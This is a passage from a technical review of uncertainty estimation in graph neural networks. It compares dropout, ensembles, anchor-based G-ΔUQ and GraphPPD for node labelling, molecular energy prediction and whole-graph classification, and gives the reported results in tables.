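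Low confidence was a better guide than variance on all five graphs, even though low confidence mostly measures aleatoric uncertainty. This is the task for which variance, the epistemic score, should have been most useful.

### An optimal score that nobody can compute

Fuchsgruber and colleagues also proved that epistemic uncertainty is the right guide for choosing nodes to label if one can calculate it exactly. Their theorem is about a Bayesian classifier that assigns probabilities to all possible labellings of the graph. They define a node's epistemic uncertainty as b/a, where a is the probability the classifier currently gives to the node's true class, and b is the probability it would give to that class if it also knew the true classes of all other nodes.

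Bayes' rule then gives

b/a = P(other true labels | known labels and this node's label) / P(other true labels | known labels).

The right side is the factor by which labelling this node raises the probability of the correct labels for all the others. Suppose a paper's true subfield has a probability of 30% now and would have 90% if all other labels were known. Its score is 3, so labelling this paper makes the correct labels for all the others three times as probable. For an ambiguous paper, the probability might rise only from 50% to 55%, which gives a score of 1.1, because most of the uncertainty would remain even with every other label known.

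The node with the highest score is therefore the best one to label next if the goal is to maximise this joint probability. The theorem does not guarantee the highest accuracy or the best sequence of several labels.

To test the theorem, Fuchsgruber and colleagues generated graphs of 100 nodes from a known random process, so they could use the true labels and probabilities. Their epistemic score clearly beat random choice, and it also did better than aleatoric and total uncertainty. The epistemic score became less effective when the classifier ignored missing links, which also carry information about classes. A GCN passes information only along existing links, so this may be a further weakness of GCN-based scores.

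The guarantee does not extend to dropout's variance, which measures how much a node's prediction changes when parts of the network are missing. The theorem is about how much the prediction would change if the other labels were known, and dropout masks add no labels. The approximating distribution q may also differ greatly from the posterior that the theorem requires.

Dropout noise is larger for nodes with few neighbours, so choosing by variance could also favour poorly connected nodes, whose labels influence few others. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. With the same dropout GCN, choosing nodes with high PageRank, a measure of how easily a random walk reaches a node, was 7 points better than random choice on PubMed but 12 points worse on Amazon Computers.

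Fuchsgruber and colleagues therefore approximated their theorem's score directly. For each unlabelled node and each possible class, they added that label to the training set, trained another classifier and measured how confident it became about the remaining nodes. They then averaged over the possible classes, weighted by their current probabilities. With a simpler graph classifier, this gave the following average accuracies:

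| Graph | Random choice | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|
| CoraML | 63.9% | 71.5% |
| CiteSeer | 81.0% | 83.4% |
| PubMed | 56.8% | 64.4% |
| Amazon Photos | 80.5% | 85.5% |
| Amazon Computers | 72.4% | 72.5% |

The gains are large on three graphs, but the approach takes a lot of computation. On CoraML, each new label requires training almost 20,000 small classifiers. The approach also depends on the classifier, and similar experiments with a GCN were unsuccessful.

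### From atoms to a molecule

In a molecular graph, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. The network usually predicts one property of the whole molecule, such as its energy or toxicity, so after several graph layers it adds up or averages the atoms' rows, a step called pooling, and passes the result through a few ordinary layers.

Pooling changes the noise in the same way as averaging over neighbours. Suppose each of 25 atoms contributes the same amount h to one entry of the molecule's vector. If dropout removes each contribution independently at p = 0.5 and rescales the rest, the sum has a mean of 25h and a standard deviation of 5h, or 20% of the mean. With 100 atoms, the standard deviation is 10h, or 10% of the mean. A larger molecule can therefore have a larger absolute spread even if all its parts are familiar. If the network takes an average instead of a sum, the larger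 molecule has the smaller spread.

A mask after pooling removes the whole entry, so the entry's standard deviation is 100% of its mean for a molecule of any size. Such a mask also fits Gal and Ghahramani's argument directly, because each molecule passes through the later layers with one random weight matrix.

Pooling can also hide an unfamiliar part of a molecule. Suppose 24 of the 25 atoms contribute a variance of 1 each and an unusual atom contributes 10. At the node level, the unusual atom's standard deviation is 3.2 times that of the others. But the variance of the sum rises only from 25 to 34, so the molecule's standard deviation is just 17% higher than if all its atoms were ordinary. These figures are only a guide, because atoms in a graph neural network exchange information before pooling and their noise is therefore not independent.

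### Predicting the energy of molecules

*Evaluating Scalable Uncertainty Estimation Methods for DNN-Based Molecular Property Prediction* (Scalia, Grambow and colleagues, 2019), an early comparison, found dropout much worse than training several networks. The task was to predict the formation enthalpy, a measure of the energy stored in a molecule's bonds, for 131,722 small organic molecules. Dropout used learned rates and 150 passes. The ensemble and bootstrapping, which trains each network on a different random resample of the data, each used 15 networks.

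Each network had a second output that estimated the noise in its prediction, and training made this output larger where errors were larger. Scalia and colleagues used the average of this output as aleatoric uncertainty and the variance between predictions as epistemic uncertainty. They tested the methods on a random split of the molecules and on a harder split in which the test molecules had core structures absent from the training set.

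To judge a score, they removed the most uncertain molecules step by step and measured the mean error of those that remained. They compared this with the error after removing the molecules whose predictions were actually the worst. The ranking error in the table is the sum of these differences over all percentiles, so lower is better:

| | Dropout | Ensemble | Bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error, random split (kcal/mol) | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
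| Ranking error by variance, random split | 46.7 | 18.8 | 19.2 |
| Ranking error by predicted noise, random split | 31.6 | 20.8 | 25.1 |
| Mean error, new core structures (kcal/mol) | 1.49 | 1.21 | 1.43 |
| Ranking error by variance, new core structures | 73.4 | 34.1 | 36.3 |
| Ranking error by predicted noise, new core structures | 52.3 | 38.7 | 40.1 |

The ranking error also depends on the size of the prediction errors, but this explains only a small part of the gap between dropout and the ensemble. On the random split, dropout's mean error was 1.3 times the ensemble's, while its ranking error was 2.5 times as large. Keeping only the molecules with the lowest variance reduced the mean error by a factor of 1.7 for dropout and 6.7 for the ensemble.

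Dropout's variance was also far too small. Intervals computed from it, assuming a normal distribution, missed their intended coverage by up to 85 percentage points on the random split, compared with at most 9 for the ensemble. One possible reason for the small variance is that learned dropout rates fall as data accumulate, and the training set had about 105,000 molecules. The number of passes is a less likely cause, because Scalia and colleagues saw no significant change when they varied it. The molecule generator discussed earlier also gained little after ten passes.

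These results agree only partly with those for misclassified nodes. Dropout's variance again ranked errors worse than its aleatoric score did. But with the ensemble and with bootstrapping, the variance ranked errors better than the predicted noise did, whereas on node graphs an ensemble's variance had done worse than its mean prediction. The kind of error may explain the difference. Scalia and colleagues suggest that most errors in their experiments came from the networks' imperfect fit rather than from noise in the data. Many errors on a citation graph come from ambiguity between subfields, and different networks may all give similarly uncertain predictions for those nodes.

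The choice between an ensemble and dropout also mattered more for molecules than for nodes. In Stadler and colleagues' tests on nodes, the two methods' mean predictions ranked errors about equally well. The ensemble was clearly better for molecular energies, though it required training 15 networks instead of one.

### Random anchors instead of masks

Later work sought diverse predictions from a single network without dropout. *Accurate and Scalable Estimation of Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (Trivedi, Heimann and colleagues, 2024) proposes G-ΔUQ, which uses random reference points called anchors. It subtracts an anchor c from a node's features x and gives the network both x − c and c. The pair contains all the information in x, but the network's predictions can vary somewhat with the anchor. At test time, the user runs the network with several anchors and takes the spread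 of the predictions as epistemic uncertainty.

All nodes share one anchor within a test pass, so the change in the input does not average out over neighbours or atoms, unlike the noise from independent dropout masks. In this respect, an anchor resembles a mask on whole feature columns.

For predictions about whole graphs, the user can apply the anchors after pooling. Extra passes then take little compute because only the final classifier has to be rerun, and the graph layers can come from a pretrained network. But like late dropout masks, this approach cannot distinguish two graphs to which the earlier layers give the same vector. Trivedi and colleagues argue that randomness in every layer is unnecessary if the anchors lead to sufficiently different predictions. They report that G-ΔUQ improved calibration for both nodes and whole graphs when the test data differed from the training data,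 for example in graph size, and that it also improved the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

They describe ensembles as the simple baseline that Bayesian methods often struggle to beat.

### Classifying whole graphs

*GraphPPD* compares dropout with ordinary networks, ensembles and its own method on whole-graph classification. For each new graph, its method takes a random sample of labelled training graphs and learns which are relevant. It then predicts the class probabilities directly and averages them over several samples.

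One set of tests covered seven collections of molecules with properties such as toxicity or activity against HIV. With one type of graph network, the AUROCs for predicting these properties were:

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Dropout | Ensemble | GraphPPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACE | 73.5% | 73.4% | 74.4% | 74.2% |
| BBBP | 68.0% | 67.9% | 69.0% | 69.8% |
| ClinTox | 86.0% | 86.3% | 88.3% | 86.7% |
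| HIV | 75.7% | 75.6% | 78.0% | 75.0% |
| SIDER | 55.3% | 55.3% | 56.8% | 57.8% |
| ToxCast | 60.9% | 60.8% | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| Tox21 | 73.2% | 73.1% | 73.8% | 74.1% |

Averaging dropout passes never changed the AUROC by more than 0.3 points. The ensemble beat the ordinary network on all seven datasets, and GraphPPD beat it on six. Across these and ten other datasets, with two types of network, dropout did not differ significantly from the ordinary network. GraphPPD and the ensembles were both significantly better than dropout but did not differ significantly from each other.

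These AUROCs measure how well a network separates, for example, toxic from harmless molecules, not how well its uncertainty identifies wrong predictions. *GraphPPD* examines the latter by sending the graphs with the highest predictive entropy to a reviewer who always gives the right answer. The combined result was better with GraphPPD than with the ordinary network, but this may be partly because GraphPPD's predictions were already better before any review.
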